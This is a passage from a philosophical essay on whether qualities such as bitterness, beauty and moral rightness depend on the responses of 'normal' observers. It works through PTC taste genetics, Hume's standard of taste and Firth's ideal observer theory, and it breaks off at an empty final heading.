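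## A bitter chemical and what happens when the majority changes

No single light looks unique green to most people with healthy eyes, so nobody can say what the normal response to unique green is. Phenylthiocarbamide (PTC, also known as phenylthiourea) does have a normal taste in most places, but what counts as normal might change. The chemical tastes very bitter to most people and of little or nothing to a large minority. People inherit this difference, so the minority could become the majority over some generations without any change in the chemical.

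In 1931 Arthur Fox, a chemist at the American company DuPont, was pouring PTC powder into a bottle when some of it got into the air. According to Scienceline's *Bitter is better* (2013), his colleague C. R. Noller complained of a bitter taste, but Fox noticed nothing. When they each licked some of the powder, Fox still found it tasteless and Noller found it even more bitter than before. Dalton could attribute his disagreements with other people to the names of colours, but Fox and Noller's disagreement was not just about names, because Fox tasted nothing.

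About 60 per cent of the people Fox asked could taste the powder. He and the geneticist Albert Blakeslee then set up a voting machine at a scientific meeting, where people tasted some crystals and pulled a lever. More than 2,500 people took part, according to *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (2000). Of these, 65.5 per cent voted for bitter, 28 per cent for tasteless and the rest for some other taste. If the majority defines "normal", the result is clear, but it depends on where the vote is held. About 30 per cent of white people in North America and Western Europe are non-tasters, compared with about half of indigenous people in India.

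"Non-taster" is also slightly misleading. *Sensitivity of Genome-Wide-Association Signals to Phenotyping Strategy* explains that non-tasters do notice PTC at much higher concentrations. The standard conditions in the equation for bitterness therefore have to specify a concentration. Most populations divide into two fairly distinct groups, so a paper strip soaked in a moderate dose separates them reasonably well.

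### The gene behind the difference

In 2003 Dennis Drayna and his colleagues traced most of the difference to a single gene, now called TAS2R38, by studying large families in Utah (Science News, *Discovery of bitter-taste gene is sweet*). The gene encodes part of a taste-bud receptor for bitter substances. Its two main versions produce proteins that differ in three amino acids, and according to *Bitter taste receptors* they explain 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in sensitivity to PTC. When researchers produced both versions of the receptor in laboratory cells, the non-taster version did not respond to PTC at any concentration they tried. Presumably non-tasters detect strong doses through another receptor.

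Non-tasters have a loss of discrimination by the test of marked samples that Dalton could have used, since tasters can sort soaked strips from plain ones without being told which is which and non-tasters can't. But tasters are not more sensitive to everything. *Perceived Bitterness of Antidesma bunius Berries Is Inversely Related to hTAS2R38-PAV Diplotype* reports that the berries of an Asian tree taste less bitter to people with the taster version of the gene.

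The majority does not seem to owe its position to any recent advantage either. *Global diversity in the TAS2R38 bitter taste receptor* examined the gene in 5,589 people from 105 populations. It found signs of ancient natural selection but no signs of selection since modern humans spread out of Africa, so the present distribution mostly reflects how populations moved and grew.

### Bennett's argument

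The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this chemical as an example in a 1965 paper, *Substance, Reality, and Primary Qualities*. Suppose the tasters died out, perhaps because non-tasters had many more children. Would PTC stop being bitter, even though nothing in the powder had changed?

The biology makes a non-taster majority fairly easy to imagine. To a first approximation, a person is a non-taster only if both copies of the gene are the non-taster version, so two non-tasters have only non-taster children. If 30 per cent of people are non-tasters and people choose partners regardless of whether they can taste the chemical, about 55 per cent of all copies are the non-taster version, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. Non-tasters would become the majority once that share passed 71 per cent. *Rapid Expansion of Phenylthiocarbamide Non-Tasters among Japanese Macaques* (Suzuki-Hashido, Hayakawa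 and colleagues, 2015) describes a non-taster version that has already spread among monkeys in the Kii area of Japan. It occurs only there and makes up 29 per cent of copies in that area.

Bennett (2001), in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism*, attributes the dispositional account of secondary qualities to Locke. If "normal observers" in that account means whoever is normal at the time, PTC stops being bitter when the people who can taste it are gone.

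That sounds odd, because people usually expect a thing to keep its qualities unless something happens to it. Bennett's defence of Locke helps to explain why taste might be an exception. He calls secondary qualities "almost epiphenomenal", meaning that they make hardly any difference to anything except how things look, taste or smell. Learning that a ball is red lets you predict how it will look and not much else, whereas learning that it is spherical lets you predict that it will roll smoothly, leave rounded dents in soft wax and have a circular cross-section.

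A colour can have large effects, but only by being seen. In Bennett's example, a driver sees a green light and drives on, a train kills him, and his death leads to a war. The taste of PTC likewise has its effects only by being tasted. PTC is highly poisonous to rats, whatever it tastes like, and a person who spits it out because of the taste may be safer than one who swallows it.

Now suppose a similar mutation spreads until dice look and feel round to everyone. The dice would still stack and leave square dents in wax, and they wouldn't roll like marbles. People would keep running into such facts and would conclude that their eyes and fingers were faulty, not that dice had become round. Bennett says the story of a shape or size version of colour-blindness "collapses under its own weight". Nobody could get around in the physical world for long without noticing the defect.

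He accepts that the difference between taste and shape is one of degree, though a very large one. Moderate warmth matters mostly for how things feel, whereas extreme heat softens metal and extreme cold freezes water. If people's sense of warmth changed, they could discover the change from these effects at the extremes. A population that had lost its PTC tasters would have no comparable facts from which to discover the change.

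The argument makes a good case that nothing else about the powder could show these later people to be wrong, but it doesn't show that the powder has stopped being bitter. One could just as well say that PTC is as bitter as ever but nobody is left who can taste it.

### Normal then or normal now

The choice between these descriptions depends on which people the phrase "normal observers" picks out:

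*Normal at the time: x is bitter at a given time if and only if x would taste bitter, in standard conditions, to those who are normal at that time.*

*Rigidified: x is bitter at a given time if and only if x would taste bitter, in standard conditions, to those who are actually normal now.*

Yates credits the idea of rigidifying to Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone, who published it in 1980. Philosophers usually add only the word "actual", because they have imaginary situations in mind. But if the tasters really do die out, the people who come after them will be as actual as we are, so the definition also needs the word "now".

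Suppose tasters are the majority today, and by the year 2400 a woman called Ruth is the last of them. The two definitions disagree about her and about children who are born non-tasters:

| Judge | Normal at the time | Rigidified |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth in 2400, who calls PTC bitter | Wrong | Right |
| A non-taster born in 2400, who grows up to call it tasteless | Right | Wrong |
| A non-taster born today, who grows up to call it tasteless | Wrong, unless non-tasters become the majority in his lifetime | Wrong |

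On the first definition, Ruth is wrong to make the same judgment her ancestors made correctly, even though her tongue works as theirs did. The child born today might also go from wrong to right without any change in him or in the powder, because enough tasters had died. The rigidified definition avoids this, but it makes everyone except Ruth wrong in 2400. The child born that year will find that all his friends agree with him, so he will never discover his error by comparing judgments with theirs.

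Ruth could sort marked strips to prove to her neighbours that she detects something. But this would not prove that PTC is bitter, because they could reply that it merely has a strange effect on her. And if they rigidify "bitter" to their own responses, they too speak truly when they call PTC tasteless. They would then mean something slightly different by "bitter" than we do, so they would not be contradicting us.

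Different qualities seem to suit different definitions. Yates considers surgery that swaps how red and green look to everyone overnight. Unless the definition of colour is rigidified, grass would be red the next morning and British post boxes would be green. Many philosophers think grass would instead stay green but look red, though Yates does not share their intuition. Peter Railton argued that "bitter" works differently from "red", since people readily accept that what is bitter to one person may be sweet to another. PTC is then bitter for tasters and tasteless for non-tasters, however many of each there are, much as relationalists say about colour. This seems the best answer for PTC, since a label reading "bitter to about 70 per cent of people" would give buyers nearly all the information they needed.

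### If everyone came to approve of cruelty

It is much harder to accept such an answer about right and wrong. Put moral approval into the equation:

*x is good if and only if x would cause moral approval in normal observers in normal conditions.*

If "normal" means normal at the time, cruelty to animals would become good if everyone came to approve of it overnight. Simon Blackburn objected that a change like this "just means that everyone has deteriorated". David Lewis raised a similar worry about his own theory of value, since people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, suggests that on such a theory there are probably possible worlds where kicking dogs is a duty. Making goodness relative to a population, as Railton proposed, does not remove the problem, because cruelty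 would still be good for any population whose normal members approved of it.

The usual reply is to rigidify the definition by tying it to the responses that people actually have. David Wiggins did this for goodness, and Lewis considered doing it for value. Kicking dogs is then wrong even in a world where everybody approves of it, because people as they actually are would disapprove. A lone objector in that world would be right, as Ruth is on the rigidified definition.

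Lewis thought rigidifying seemed "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away". One reason to agree with him is that the dog-kickers can rigidify their definition too. Kicking dogs is good by their definition and wrong by ours, and rigidifying gives no reason to prefer ours.

Sean Holland developed this kind of difficulty into an argument against dispositional theories of value. In Yates's slightly altered version, people on Earth judge an action good only if someone does it out of duty, while people on Twin Earth judge it good only if it has good consequences. If each population rigidifies, "good" means something different on each planet, and the two cannot really disagree. Yet they seem to be having the same dispute that philosophers have on Earth. Mark LeBar replied that the two populations must differ in temperament. If this difference does not justify the other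 planet's judgments, we need not worry about them. If it does, insisting on our own responses would be chauvinistic. The reply may save response-dependence, but in the second case it does so by giving up rigidifying.

Rigidifying also rules out changes that might be harmless or even good. Railton imagined a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and a stranger called Bill. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows of the connection, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. If goodness depends on our present feelings about family, it is still morally better for Ed to talk to Ethan. A society that approves of slavery is a more troubling case. If its members had rigidified "good" to their own responses, later opponents of slavery could never have been right in that sense of the word.

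Koons argues instead that even if only actual people count, they may not respond alike. Defenders of response-dependence often hope that people would agree under ideal conditions, with full knowledge and a vivid sense of what is at stake. Koons thinks this hope relies on "the myth of the innocent disposition", the idea that everyone has a basic set of responses which moral beliefs and upbringing have not affected. Under ideal conditions, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while someone else might see nothing wrong with killing them painlessly for food. Requiring the judges to have the correct moral commitments would be circular, and removing all their commitments would leave responses too crude to settle most moral questions.

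He is criticising theories based on feelings and desires. He finds theories based on judgments less worrying, because it is easier to criticise a judgment as irrational. Within those limits, the criticism seems right about rigidifying, because rigidifying can hold a response fixed only if people share a single response. The same problem arises today for PTC in any population where half the people taste it and half do not.

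But Koons doesn't establish that people would keep disagreeing about everything. Full knowledge might change their commitments as well as their responses, and people who disagree about eating meat mostly agree about kicking dogs for fun. As with unique green, a defender could restrict the rigidified equation to cases where actual people would agree. Cruelty would then stay wrong whatever later generations felt, though the equation would not settle whether eating meat is wrong.

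## Hume's wine tasters and the critic who lacks taste

PTC can be bitter for one person and tasteless for another without either being wrong, and many people would say the same about beauty. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty is a matter of feeling and not a quality in objects, but denies that everyone's feelings are equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he wrote the essay in some haste after he withdrew two others from a planned book and his publisher told him that the rest was too thin to bind.

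The proverb that there is no disputing about tastes supports the opposing view, but Hume replies that nobody sticks to it when two works differ greatly in merit. If someone rated John Ogilby, a minor poet, as highly as Milton, we would take him no more seriously than if he said a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

### Beauty and the healthy eye

Hume looks for a standard by comparing beauty with colour. People call the colour that a thing shows in daylight, to a healthy eye, its "true and real colour", even though he thinks colour itself is only a "phantasm of the senses". A man with a fever does not expect others to trust his palate, and a man with jaundice does not pronounce on colours. If people whose taste was in a sound state mostly agreed in their feelings about a poem, we could get an idea of perfect beauty in the same way. The standard conditions are a calm and collected mind that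 is attending to the work. As a basic equation, this might read:

*x is beautiful if and only if x would please people of sound taste in favourable conditions.*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume probably did not mean anything like this as a definition. He held that verdicts of taste are neither true nor false, and that nobody can infer a thing's beauty before feeling it. Calling a poem beautiful also recommends it, whereas calling ice cold does not. But either way, Hume still has to show that a good critic's feelings are a better guide than a bad critic's.

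### A key at the bottom of the cask

Hume thinks that many people fail to feel a work's beauty because they lack delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a large cask of highly regarded wine. Both said it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laughed at them both, but when the cask was emptied, there was an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

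Hume altered the story to suit his purpose. MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, points out that in Cervantes's version one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody laughs. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, adds that Cervantes's tasters only name a flavour, while Hume's also treat it as a fault. The changes turn a tall tale about sharp senses into a dispute between a minority and a majority about how good the wine is.

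A majority vote would have gone against the kinsmen. The key vindicates them because anyone can see it, including those who could not taste it. Marked squares of cloth could vindicate people who can tell red from green in much the same way. This is only one trial, but it would be remarkable if the kinsmen had named leather and iron by luck.

Each kinsman also missed the flavour that the other noticed. Hume defines delicacy as having organs so fine that they "allow nothing to escape them", so Shelley concludes that neither man had it and that perhaps no real person does. That reading seems too strict, because Hume calls the kinsmen's taste delicate a few lines after the definition. He probably thought that delicacy comes in degrees.

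A bigger problem is that the key proves only that iron and leather had been in the wine, not that they made it worse. Sverdlik (1986), in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*, notes that the people who laughed could now admit that both flavours were there and call them interesting, or even an improvement. Drinkers pay extra for the taste of an oak barrel in wine, and they could not learn from seeing the barrel whether they ought to like it.

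Many qualities of art also have nothing like the key to confirm them. Sverdlik doubts that any discovery about how Scarlatti composed a sonata could settle a disagreement between two listeners about whether it sounds bittersweet. Similarly, a ham can taste smoky even if nobody smoked it. So the story is a fair analogy for noticing what is in a work, but Hume needs something else to show that what a good critic notices is a merit or a fault.

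### How to convince a bad critic

He finds it in what he calls the rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. The essay contains few examples. In another work, he says that painters should balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure looks ugly by suggesting falls and pain. Hume compares producing such a rule to finding the key. Suppose that Felix drinks the kinsmen's wine and finds nothing wrong with it. The argument that should convince him goes as follows:

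1. Show Felix a principle, such as that a taste of iron spoils wine.
2. Illustrate it with examples that he feels for himself. Give him several wines that taste strongly of iron. He dislikes them all, so he accepts the principle on the evidence of his own palate.
3. Prove that the same principle applies to the present wine, perhaps by showing him the key.
4. Felix did not feel the principle's effect in this case. He "must conclude, upon the whole, that the fault lies in himself".

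Felix finds a conflict by comparing his own responses, without anyone taking a vote. He probably would never have found it without help, because each response seemed fine by itself. A non-taster of PTC could learn about his tongue in a similar way. If he finds a strong solution bitter, watches somebody dilute it and then tastes nothing, he has good evidence that he is failing to taste something that is still there.

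The argument works only if Felix's responses to the clear cases are sound. If he enjoys a strong taste of iron, the examples in step 2 will persuade him that the principle is false, and he will have no conflict to explain. His response has shifted, but he has not lost discrimination, and his palate may be as sharp as the kinsmen's. The argument gives him no reason to think that he is at fault.

Sverdlik finds two further ways it can fail. Felix may still be unable to taste the iron after it is pointed out, and in a dispute about a poem there is no cask to empty. One could then examine his senses or ask many other people, but the principle alone would not settle the dispute. Felix may also withdraw the principle. He has just enjoyed a wine with iron in it, so he can say that iron does not always spoil wine. Hume gives him some support when he says of the Italian poet Ariosto, who broke many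 of the rules, that if the supposed faults turn out to please, "they cannot be faults".

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, therefore thinks "must conclude" is too strong. A rule of art gives a reason that other considerations can outweigh. Unnatural proportions may spoil an Italian baroque painting but not a cubist one. He imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's far hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its distance, which the other had not noticed. One such observation proves little, but if the same visitor keeps making them all afternoon, the other has good reason to admit that his companion has the more delicate taste. This correction seems sensible, and it leaves most of Hume's argument intact.

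It is also risky to infer that a faint taste is bad because a strong one is. A mouthful of salt is disgusting, but a pinch improves soup. Felix could accept that a strong taste of iron ruins wine but suggest that a trace does no harm, or even helps. He cannot test this himself, because he does not notice the trace. Somebody with a keener palate has to say whether it is unpleasant, and Felix needs a reason to trust that person.

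### Five marks and a joint verdict

Hume describes the people worth trusting, whom he calls true judges, by five marks. He also says what goes wrong when a critic lacks one of them:

| Mark | A critic without it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notices only the coarser and more obvious qualities |
| Practice | Is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | Admires trivial merits, having known nothing better |
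| Freedom from prejudice | Lets friendship, enmity or local habits distort his feelings |
| Good sense | Misses merits of design and reasoning |

Most people fall short in at least one respect, so true judges are rare. Hume says their joint verdict is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He admits that it may be hard to tell them from pretenders, but says that whether somebody has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other.

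Shelley suggests why the verdict has to be joint. If one true judge disagrees with Felix about a poem, the two may simply differ in temperament, in which case neither is at fault. Each further judge who disagrees with Felix makes this harder to believe. But however many do, he can suppose that another judge somewhere would agree with him. A joint verdict therefore cannot silence him as completely as a principle he accepts would.

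It is even easier for a dissenter to hold out against real experts. Sverdlik imagines an amateur who disagrees about a Chinese vase with a historian of Chinese pottery. No real critic is perfect, so the amateur can admit that the historian is generally the better judge but insist that this vase falls in a blind spot. Sverdlik argues that the amateur need not even think the historian more likely to be right, because opinions need not converge smoothly as people learn more. Someone who gets to know classical music a little better may go from loving Tchaikovsky to despising him. This is a fair reason to be wary of relying on one expert, but it seems less persuasive when many experts from different backgrounds agree, since they are unlikely all to have the same blind spot.

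If true judges are real people, they sometimes make mistakes, and even the best of them often disagree. Shelley therefore prefers to treat them as ideal, like the idealised moral judges later philosophers proposed. But he recognises that nobody can then get their verdict to settle an actual dispute.

### The charge of circularity

Felix might also ask how anyone identified the true judges. Critics of Hume have complained since at least 1938 that his account is circular. Kivy's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), which Windsor quotes, contains the best-known version. According to this complaint, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. If Hume's account offers nothing more, nobody can identify the good critics without already knowing which works are good.

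Kivy thought the circle affected only practice and comparison, which seem to require experience of good art. People can check someone's good sense and freedom from prejudice outside the arts. For delicacy, he proposed looking for people who are emotionally sensitive in general. Windsor agrees with Kivy about sense and prejudice but not about delicacy. Hume advised emotionally sensitive people to cultivate their taste to compensate for their sorrows, so he evidently did not expect them to have good taste already.

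Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle at most prevents people from identifying the true judges, whose verdicts might still determine what is beautiful. This resembles Tye's claim that either John or Jane sees the blue chip correctly, although nobody may ever know which. Windsor objects that if the true judges can't be identified, the standard is useless in practice and there is no reason to believe it exists. James Noxon defended the circle as an accurate piece of history, in which works survive because connoisseurs protect them, and connoisseurs earn their standing by appreciating such works. That may explain how some people gained authority over taste, but it doesn't show whether they deserve it.

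Windsor's own answer relies on works that have pleased people for centuries. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day. People can draw principles from such works and use them to find critics with delicate taste, who can then judge other works. The approval of true judges is needed only at the last stage, so the circle disappears.

This depends on durable popularity being a good sign of merit and independent of the judges. Both assumptions are open to some doubt. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, partly thanks to the critic Roberto Longhi. Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, but Bunyan's reputation has risen a good deal since. Hume himself says that people of delicate taste spread their admiration to others, and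 Shelley infers that a work wins universal approval only after true judges have approved it.

Windsor replies that it does not matter who starts the admiration as long as it spreads and lasts. He seems right about works that later readers come to enjoy, because a critic can draw attention to a merit but cannot make people feel it. His reply is weaker for works that survive mainly because schools teach them.

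It also helps with a puzzle MacLachlan raises about the wine. The kinsmen were a small minority and were right, whereas Hume corrects the bad critic by showing that he departs from the general judgment. The two cases are consistent if the general judgment covers only the clear cases. The crowd, too, would presumably have disliked a wine that tasted strongly of iron. Ordinary people's responses then supply the principles, and the better judges apply them where most people notice nothing.

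Kivy thought that a regress remained even without the circle. Calling a critic's sense "good" already expresses approval of it, so a dispute about poems may turn into a dispute about critics. Hume answers that everybody values the five marks. That is plausible for most arts, but Windsor suggests that people may best appreciate some dance music when intoxicated, which would make good sense a doubtful qualification for judging it.

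### Differences without fault

Hume allows two kinds of disagreement in which nobody is at fault, and he says that no standard can settle them. The first comes from temperament. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and some people prefer comedy while others prefer tragedy or odes. The second comes from the customs of an age or country. Modern readers need some effort to enjoy poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, although such scenes are not a fault in the poems.

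Given these exceptions, Hume can call fewer dissenters defective than the five marks suggest. A reader who prefers Ovid to Tacitus lacks nothing, but one who sees no merit in Tacitus at all may well be missing something, since Hume thinks it an error to approve of one style and condemn all the rest. Roughly, Hume can fault a critic for a loss of discrimination, but many shifted responses are blameless. It is unclear what he should say about Felix if Felix likes the taste of iron. Hume believes that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, which suggests that Felix has a defect, but he has no argument that would prove it to Felix.

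Windsor would give up the assumption that all people share one set of principles of taste. He proposes separate "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own principles and good judges. A dissenter could then be wrong by the standards of the community whose art he is judging, but normal in another community.

Hume refuses to make the same allowance for morals. He can excuse an ancient poet for describing cruelty without condemning it, but he still counts the omission as a real blemish in the poem. Hume writes that a man confident of his moral standard will rightly refuse to change his feelings to please any author. But confidence is a poor test of a moral standard. Hume thought religious hatred disfigured two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, yet he reports that such sentiments won great applause in Paris, where the audience was presumably as confident as he was.

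Hume's argument about the bad critic might have served him better. He could have shown the Parisians a play in which heroes of another religion treat Catholics with the same hatred. If it repelled them, he could have asked what made their own heroes different. They would probably have answered that their own religion was true, and he would then have had to argue about theology instead of taste.

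## Firth's ideal observer

A play with the religions reversed would have tested the Parisians for one fault, partiality. In Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), the standard of right and wrong is an imagined judge who has no faults of this kind. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's general formula, which for rightness amounts to this:

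*"x is right" means "any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way".*

The reaction is something like a feeling of approval. It can't be the belief that x is right, because the formula would then explain rightness by a belief about rightness. An ideal observer doesn't have to exist, just as nobody has to look at the apple in the closed cupboard. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on such a theory the observer's approval determines which acts are right rather than merely tracking their rightness.

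Firth also wanted his analysis to be "absolutist". Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that this rules out terms like "I" or "here", whose meaning varies with the speaker. So if one person calls an act right and another calls it wrong, they contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this lets Firth account for real moral disagreement, which is difficult for many theories that link moral truth to someone's state of mind.

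### What disqualifies a moral judge

Firth found the ideal observer's characteristics by looking at how people rank moral judges and the grounds on which they disqualify one another or themselves. Suppose Maria is the only magistrate in a farming district. During a drought, her nephew Paul diverted a stream to save his beans, and his neighbour Rosa lost her maize. Maria rules that Paul did not wrong Rosa. Rosa could object on several grounds, each of which corresponds to a characteristic on Firth's list.

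Maria may not know that Rosa had warned Paul in writing, but the ideal observer would, because it is omniscient about non-ethical facts, including everyone's motives and all the consequences. Limiting its knowledge to the relevant facts would require already knowing what bears on whether Paul did wrong. If the observer knows everything, we can then define a relevant fact as one that makes a difference to how the observer would react. The philosopher Richard Brandt included this account of relevance in a list of the theory's merits, which Kawall quotes.

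The observer's omniscience cannot extend to ethical facts. If the observer disapproved of Paul's act because it knew the act was wrong, the act would have to be wrong already, which is the difficulty Socrates raised for Euthyphro. Ben-Moshe points out that, for the same reason, nobody can define the observer's conditions as whatever leads to the right verdict.

The ideal observer is also omnipercipient, which means it imagines every fact as vividly as if it were perceiving it. Maria, by contrast, may know that Rosa lost her maize and still have only a dim idea of what the winter will be like without it. People sometimes decline to judge a case because they cannot imagine what those involved went through.

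Another obvious complaint is that Paul is Maria's nephew. The ideal observer is disinterested, meaning that it has no interests that can be described only by naming a particular person or using a word like "my". Maria's wish that her nephew should prosper is such an interest, but a wish that farmers should not go hungry is not. Kawall, drawing on work by Cynthia Stark, notes that an impartial observer could still approve when someone favours her loved ones, so people need not always treat relatives like strangers. The observer might approve if Maria lent money to Paul and not to Rosa, but disapprove if she favoured him in court.

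Maria may also hold a grudge against Rosa. The observer is dispassionate, meaning it has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should instead be passionate, because passion gives people a motive to act and keeps ethics within human reach. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, since Firth's definition allows the observer to feel distress at hunger, no matter who is hungry.

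Finally, Maria might excuse Paul on Monday and condemn him on Friday without having learned anything new. The ideal observer is consistent, meaning that it always reacts to the same act in the same way. Requiring it to treat similar acts alike would be harder, because someone would first have to say which similarities matter morally.

Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God", but he left out love and compassion. In a passage Campbell quotes, he says that these virtues may make someone a better person without making him a better judge. Their value to a judge, "considered solely as a judge", lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with them.

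### What "otherwise normal" brings in

Firth's last requirement is that the observer is otherwise a normal human being. Most of what the observer would approve of depends on this. An intelligence with no human feelings could meet all the other requirements and be indifferent to Rosa's hunger, and another could meet them and enjoy hunger wherever it occurred. Firth could leave compassion off his list of requirements only because a normal person who vividly imagines someone's suffering, and has no stake in it, tends to mind it.

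The definition of the ideal observer therefore relies on the notion of a normal judge, which raises the same questions about normality as before. If "normal" means usual, the observer's verdicts would change whenever human feelings did, and rigidifying the definition would have the same drawbacks as before. If "normal" means having decent moral feelings, the definition is circular. It is also hard to say what remains of normal psychology in someone with no attachments to particular people, since normal people have many.

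Campbell replaces "otherwise normal" with two explicit requirements. His observer must be benevolent, caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures as an end in itself. It must also be minimal, with the simplest psychology that allows it to be informed, rational and benevolent. This makes the account clearer, because no features of ordinary human nature can enter it unnoticed.

The drawback is that the description now settles some of the most disputed questions in ethics. Campbell concludes that welfare is the only essential moral value and arrives at a form of utilitarianism. He also accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Someone who thinks that promises matter apart from welfare will say that Campbell has described the wrong observer. They would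 then be arguing about which observer is ideal, much as people who disagree about a poem can end up arguing about critics.

### Brandt's qualified judge

Firth's formula is about what "right" means. If it is correct, anyone who says "Paul did wrong, but any ideal observer would approve" is contradicting herself, as she would be if she called a bachelor married. That seems too strong, because someone who believes that right acts are the ones God commands might say this about Paul without misunderstanding any of the words.

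Brandt avoided this problem in a 1959 book. According to Ben-Moshe, Brandt's "Qualified Attitude Method" used a similar figure mainly to provide a standard of correctness for moral judgments, rather than to analyse the meaning of moral terms. The religious believer and Brandt can then agree about what "wrong" means while disagreeing about how to tell whether a judgment is correct.

But Brandt can't defend his standard simply by appealing to the meaning of words, so he needs another reason for people to accept it. He gives one in his list of merits. The theory explains why people value the advice of knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why they abandon their earlier moral opinions on finding that these reflected self-interest or a lack of information. This is decent evidence that people already use something like the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is complete,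 because they might also value other qualities in an adviser. Brandt's version still seems the safer of the two, and Maria can carry out the same checks with either.

### Lewis on what we would value

David Lewis's related theory concerns value in general. His definition in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of a paper from 1989, is in effect a basic equation for things of the right kind:

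*x is a value if and only if, in ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value x.*

Michael Smith explains the appeal of theories like Lewis's and Firth's in the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Three plausible claims seem to conflict: moral judgments express beliefs; somebody who makes a moral judgment must, in some sense, have a motive to act on it; and motives involve desires, which are distinct from beliefs. If the belief is about what people would favour under suitable conditions, it is linked to desire.

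For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates this with his own smoking. He often wanted a cigarette but wished that he didn't, so he desired smoking without valuing it. Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question that the people concerned can have. This resembles omnipercipience, but Lewis does not add Firth's other requirements. Some philosophers would also require knowledge of all the relevant facts. Lewis thought that such knowledge matters for weighing values against one another, not for deciding what the values are.

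Maria can use the method Lewis calls canonical to find out whether family loyalty is a value. She imagines as fully as she can what life would be like with and without it, and notices whether she wants to want it. She could still be mistaken about whether she has imagined it fully enough.

The answer also depends on who "we" are. On López de Sa's reading, "we" are the people disposed to value the thing in question exactly as the speaker is. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, adds that in the limiting case a speaker may be speaking only for himself, and quotes Lewis's description of his own position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Suppose that Maria would value family loyalty under ideal conditions and Omar would not. If "we" included them both, family loyalty would not be a value, and neither would anything else on which anybody differed. There might then be very few values,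 or none. If each of them instead uses "we" to mean people with similar dispositions, Maria can truly call loyalty a value and Omar can truly deny it, but they do not contradict each other.

On this reading, Maria can be wrong about a value, for instance because she has imagined it badly, but her underlying dispositions cannot be abnormal, because "we" are by definition people who share them. Lewis makes the ideal conditions much easier to approach than Firth does, but others may not share his standard.

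A complete list of values would not tell Maria how to rule either. Smith notes that Lewis's account of value is not an account of rightness, which would have to be derived from it. Lewis also denied that everyday ethics is about producing the best consequences, so he might not have told Maria to bring about the most valuable outcome even if she knew what it was.

### When ideal observers disagree

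Firth cannot let the standard vary with the speaker, so it matters whether two ideal observers could react differently to Paul's act. His list gives them the same information and removes their attachments, but normal people also differ in temperament. One observer might approve because he cares more about Paul's need for water, while the other disapproves because he cares more about Rosa's claim to it. Paul's act would then not be right, since the formula requires every ideal observer to approve. If "wrong" requires every ideal observer to disapprove, the act would not be wrong either. This case is similar to that of the blue chip, which looked pure blue to only some of the people who passed the tests.

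Firth's defenders could add further characteristics until all the observers agreed. But they would need a reason for each addition other than that it produced agreement or led to the right verdicts.

Another reply is to accept the disagreement. Ben-Moshe quotes Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers would agree about only some moral issues, the theory lies between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. This seems the best reply, and it resembles restricting the equation for colour to cases where normal observers agree. But it means that some sincere moral disputes have no correct answer, or none that holds for everybody.

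Ben-Moshe uses the impartial spectator of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher, to suggest how agreement and disagreement might be divided up. Smith thought that people form an idea of this spectator by judging others and being judged. They learn to view their own interests and other people's "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either side. Smith allowed that standards could properly differ from place to place. Manners that counted as very polite in Russia would have seemed rude at the French court, and spending that was acceptable for a Polish nobleman would have been extravagant for a citizen of Amsterdam.

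On Ben-Moshe's reading, a society first forms its own impartial spectator, who is fair by local standards. Slaveholders could have a spectator who was perfectly fair between one slaveholder and another. A universal spectator, who considers everyone an act affects, then limits what local standards may permit and rules out slavery. The proposal explains the difference between politeness and slavery well. It is less helpful about the stream, where both farmers already count and the question is how much weight each farmer's claim should get.

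### Can anyone know how the observer would react?

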